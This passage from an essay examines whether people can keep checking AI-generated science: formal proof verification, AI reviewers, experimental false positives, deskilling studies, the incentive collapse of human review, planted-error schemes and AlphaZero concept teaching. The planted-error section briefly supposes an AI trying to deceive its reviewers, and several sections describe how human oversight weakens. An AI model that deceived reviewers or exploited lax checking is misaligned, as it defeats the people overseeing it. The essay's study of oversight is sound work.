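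The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. Slower growth guarantees an advantage only on large enough problems, and a deployed encryption system has a fixed size, so the algorithm could still be too slow to break it. For example, suppose one attack on a system of size n needs 2^((log₂ n)³) steps and another needs 2^(n/4). The quasi-polynomial attack is much faster when n is 100,000, but when n is 1,024 it needs 2^1000 steps, compared with 2^256 for the exponential one.

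A panel of cryptographers had to determine whether the theorem applied to systems in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

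These conclusions deserve different amounts of trust. Other cryptographers can compare the theorem with the standards and check the panel's reasoning. Predicting how quickly the attack will improve relies on intuition, which cryptographers developed when people were doing most of the searching. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that intuition may be a poor guide to how fast AI systems will find improvements.

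### More proofs than people can read

Terence Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports Tao's view that digestion is "subjective and human-paced", so it falls behind when the other two speed up. Tao imagines a problem that has a verified proof but no expert who can give a talk on it or answer questions about it. Panidapu calls it "proof indigestion" when proofs arrive faster than mathematicians can absorb them, and notes that mathematicians must take time away from their own research to deal with them.

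The backlog of results to check is already large. According to Quanta Magazine, only about a third of the 706 results OpenAI released on 6 October came with formal proofs, so people or programs still had to verify roughly 470. If each of the 706 occupied five experts for a month, as the Yang–Mills result did, reviewing them all would take nearly 300 years of one person's time, though most would need much less.

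Experts may put off reading a proof because a formal version exists. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof of a theorem that Yuen had wanted to prove since establishing a weaker version in 2016. Yuen had not yet studied the proof but presumed it was correct, partly because a Lean version supposedly existed. That presumption is reasonable, but if every specialist relies on it, nobody will have checked that the formal statement matches the original problem.

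AI has made verification much faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Human referees had missed them, so machine checking can improve on human checking as well as replace it.

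Definitions are harder to check this way. Panidapu quotes Kontorovich, who argues that AI can formalize proofs only because people have built Mathlib, a shared library of carefully chosen definitions. In May 2026 Meta published what it described as formal versions of 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine says they are riddled with errors.

AI reviewers could help check the definitions too. One system could translate a formal statement back into English without seeing the original English, and a person could compare the two versions. But a system trained on thousands of descriptions of Goldbach's conjecture might detect two primes and a sum and describe the faulty version as the conjecture. If the AI that wrote the statement makes the same mistake, a second AI adds little. And if a reviewer gives only a verdict, people have to trust the reviewer instead of the author.

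A reviewer is much more useful when it produces something people can check. In a post shared by skybrian, a mathematician working on Fermat's Last Theorem describes asking Claude Fable and ChatGPT to write an account of a theory together. The mathematician then gave it to the makers of a formalization tool. By the next day, the tool had found an explicit counterexample to one claim, an error the two AI systems had not caught. The mathematician could check the counterexample directly, without trusting any of the three systems.

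Organizations could test an AI reviewer by planting errors. They could take a few hundred correct formal statements, change a symbol or drop a condition in half of them, and count how many changes the reviewer catches and how many correct statements it wrongly flags. A good score would justify using it to choose which statements people read first, at least when the AI that wrote them is not trying to deceive its reviewers.

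### When the check is an experiment

Biologists and chemists have to test claims about nature by experiment, because software can't verify them the way it verifies a formal proof. Experiments sometimes give the wrong answer, and this matters more when an AI system can produce a great many claims. Suppose it proposes 1,000 proteins as drug targets, and 50 of them are right. A test confirms 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. That gives 40 correct confirmations and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed targets are wrong. Repeating the test independently on those 88 leaves 32 right targets and about two wrong ones, but it also rejects eight right ones.

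A working proof checker such as Lean can check a million bad proofs without regularly accepting false theorems. In experimental science, however, a large number of AI proposals makes each confirmation less trustworthy unless researchers raise their standards or the proposals get better. Researchers can repeat only so many tests, so someone has to choose which claims are worth retesting.

Repeating a test also does not help when it measures the wrong thing, just as checking a proof does not help when the theorem is misstated. RNA researchers had this problem with mapping experiments until they used mutations to check the base pairs. Similarly, the crystal structure of the molecule that a Foldit player designed showed that it binds to its target, but did not show that it would help a patient.

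In a trial of two heart drugs, counting deaths revealed a danger that measuring heartbeats more accurately would not have. Patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. Doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s because they assumed that fewer irregular heartbeats meant fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

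## Will people keep the skill and the motive to check?

People can fail to check AI's work well because they have lost the skill, because they never learned it when AI did the work that would have taught them, or because they have the skill but no longer use it. The remedies differ, since practice may restore a lost skill but won't help someone who sees no reason to look closely.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

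In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the AI was on some days and off on others.

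The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced, when the doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
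| Before the AI arrived | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors detected adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have caught.

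But the centres also got busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may explain the fall. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were hurrying.

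The detection rate with the AI on is another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Adding that to the original 28.4% gives roughly 36%, but the doctors' rate with the AI was only 25.3%. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were rushed, or they searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

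Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had made doctors worse at working without it. In their own data, AI appears to add about 3 percentage points to detection when we compare examinations with and without it after its introduction, but detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI was introduced. As with Quantum Moves, comparing against a weak baseline can exaggerate how much a partner contributes.

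Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to it finding adenomas and stopped searching as hard, rather than lost any skill. They had 27.6 years' experience on average and seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Turning the AI off for several months would help distinguish these explanations, since attention should recover faster than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI.

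### Learning with the answers available

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place is stronger, because it comes from a randomized experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

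The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which is worrying for oversight because debugging means finding out why code is wrong. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and a typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught people how the library worked.

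They also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
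| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So AI help seems compatible with learning if people use it to understand the work. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. To find out whether these habits protect learning, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use the assistant.

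The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a year later. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need less human involvement.

Developers often report learning from AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work they couldn't do before. This is compatible with the experiment, because developers may be able to do work with AI that they can't do or check alone.

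An employer or university that sees only AI-assisted work cannot easily tell who has learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that enforces no limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao then checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that people who use AI to supplement practice get through the contests' qualifying rounds, while those who use it to replace practice do not. Yao didn't assign people to either habit, so those who qualified may also have been more talented or more determined. Still, an exam without AI is a sensible way to test whether someone can work without it.

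### Why careful checking stops paying

Suppose an AI drafts reports, and a firm pays a reviewer a bonus of R for every report that turns out to be correct. Reviewing a report carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and catches 80% of the AI's mistakes. If a share p of the drafts are wrong, careful review raises the reviewer's expected bonus by 0.8 × p × R. It is worth the effort only if that is at least $1, so R must be at least 1/(0.8p):

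| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | Firm's average payment per report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12.25 |
| 1% | $125 | $124.75 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,249.75 |

The reviewer does one dollar's worth of work in every row, but the firm's cost rises because it also pays the bonus on all the reports that the AI got right by itself.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm might respond by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that the problem affects every payment rule based only on whether the final answers are right. A better rule may slow the rise in cost, but can't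 stop it from growing without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Less checking is sometimes the right response to better AI. In the bottom row, catching one mistake takes $1,250 worth of effort, which would be wasteful if a mistake costs $500. The paradox matters when mistakes are both rare and very expensive, as they could be if an AI system helped approve drugs or run a power grid.

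People seem to relax when they expect the AI to be right. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. People in both experiments may have trusted the AI more, as people often did in the oversight experiments where seeing its verdict made them less accurate, so neither finding proves that they were calculating their expected pay.

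People also check results for reasons other than money. Experts reviewed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without pay, but volunteers would be harder to find for the several hundred less famous results that OpenAI released earlier the same month.

### Planting errors

A firm could avoid the rising cost by paying only when a reviewer corrects one of the AI's mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus would still have to be $1,250, but a careful reviewer would earn it only once in 1,250 reports, so the firm would pay an average of $1 per report. But reviewers might work for months without a bonus. The firm would also have to find out who was right whenever a reviewer disagreed with the AI, which in science can take years.

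Planted errors solve both problems. Suppose the firm puts a mistake in 5% of the drafts and pays the reviewer $25 for each one caught. Careful checking then earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 per report, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The firm knows the right answers in advance, though it also has to pay for creating the mistakes.

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind. Companies that hire people to label data already mix in test questions with known answers, but if the AI gets those right, a reviewer can pass by copying it. So the AI's answer must be wrong on the test items, and reviewers must not be able to recognize them without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing real mistakes that people caught earlier.

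The evidence for the method comes from simulations based on a political survey and protein data. The method reached the same precision as the alternatives with about 80% less money on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins. But the simulated reviewers chose their effort exactly as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how much real people would improve.

Planted errors should also help reviewers keep their skill. Someone who checks 1,000 reports from an AI with a 0.1% error rate will encounter about one genuine mistake. Planting errors in 5% of the reports adds about 50 more, and the reviewer can quickly learn which of those they missed. This practice and feedback come much closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition.

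Reviewers may become good at finding only the kinds of errors that people know how to plant. Reusing real mistakes makes the planted errors more natural, but it is limited to mistakes that somebody has caught. If the AI is more capable than its overseers, the most important errors may be of a kind that nobody has caught yet.

Cachon also recommends making inspection quicker, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. A tool that halves the effort of checking would halve every bonus in the table above, but that saving disappears if the AI's error rate then halves too. Knowing which tasks the AI does badly may help more, because people can then concentrate on cases where p is still high.

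### Can a superhuman system teach people?

Better AI may weaken people's motive to check, but it can also teach them new things. Go professionals improved after they began studying with engines, though they could rarely explain the engines' moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract specific chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders.

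When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network represents the position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as another list, v, which gives each position a score, v·z, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The search for concepts went like this:

1. They collected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The ideas needed for these positions were probably ones the program had learned late in its training.
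2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a v that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. They favoured a v with few nonzero entries, to keep the concept simple.
3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
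4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would remain.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts, and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

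| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the ideas, White moves a bishop to a square where Black will want to chase it away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen and still be better. The bishop move looks like a waste of time because the bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached directly. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

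After the lessons, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a player who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson. After the lesson, the player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle for the same concept because Black could try to hold on to extra material.

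The study had only four players, and one of them hardly improved. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had used such a comparison when teaching the program. The players may therefore have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange-looking answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual moves. They also didn't test whether the lessons lasted or helped the players win games.

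Learning from the machine can also weaken oversight. A person who adopts AlphaZero's judgments becomes a stronger player but may start to share its mistakes, and so could add less to the machine's judgment than before. Overseers should therefore also learn from evidence that doesn't depend on the machine, such as experimental results.

### Training scientists who can check AI

Prasanna Tambe, who took part in the discussion with Cachon, suggested taking AI away periodically to keep people's skills sharp. But in the colonoscopy study, the doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, alternating between days with and without it was not enough. Longer periods without it might work better, or doctors might need to see how many adenomas they had missed.

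Scientists could also get feedback on their judgments by writing down a prediction before they see the AI's. A chemist could predict which of ten molecules will bind to a protein, look at the AI's ranking, and compare both with the laboratory results. Over a few hundred molecules, the chemist would learn where their intuition is reliable and where to defer to the AI. The grandmasters also chose a move before seeing AlphaZero's, but the study didn't compare this with showing them the answer immediately.

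Students may also need to keep working on problems that AI could solve. Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested this directly, though very briefly. The AI assistant could have completed both tasks, but the programmers who worked without it learned more. They also made more errors and then did much better on the debugging questions, so doing the work may be especially important for people who will later check AI's work.

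| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | no direct test here; detection fell in colonoscopy despite frequent days without AI |
| Asking AI for explanations as well as answers | higher quiz scores, but people chose their own methods |
| Exams without AI | records of programming contests, with no random assignment |
| Predicting before seeing the AI's answer | four grandmasters improved, with no comparison group |
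| Planted errors with a bonus for catching them | theory and simulated reviewers |
| Practice problems that AI could solve | a randomized experiment lasting about an hour |

Apprenticeship problems, which students solve to learn the field, are the hardest of these to keep because someone has to fund the work. A doctoral student used to learn by proving a small theorem that was also worth publishing. If an AI system can prove the theorem in an afternoon, the student still learns from proving it, but a journal has less reason to publish the proof and a supervisor has less reason to wait for it. Universities would have to give credit for what the student learned, perhaps by testing whether they can find the errors in an unfamiliar proof without help.

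A longer experiment could show whether that is worth doing. A university could randomly assign new doctoral students to spend their first year using AI freely, using it only after attempting each problem themselves, or not using it at all. At the end of the year, all of them would check the same AI-written papers, some with planted errors. The university should count false alarms as well as missed errors, and test the students again a year or two later, after all of them have been using AI freely.
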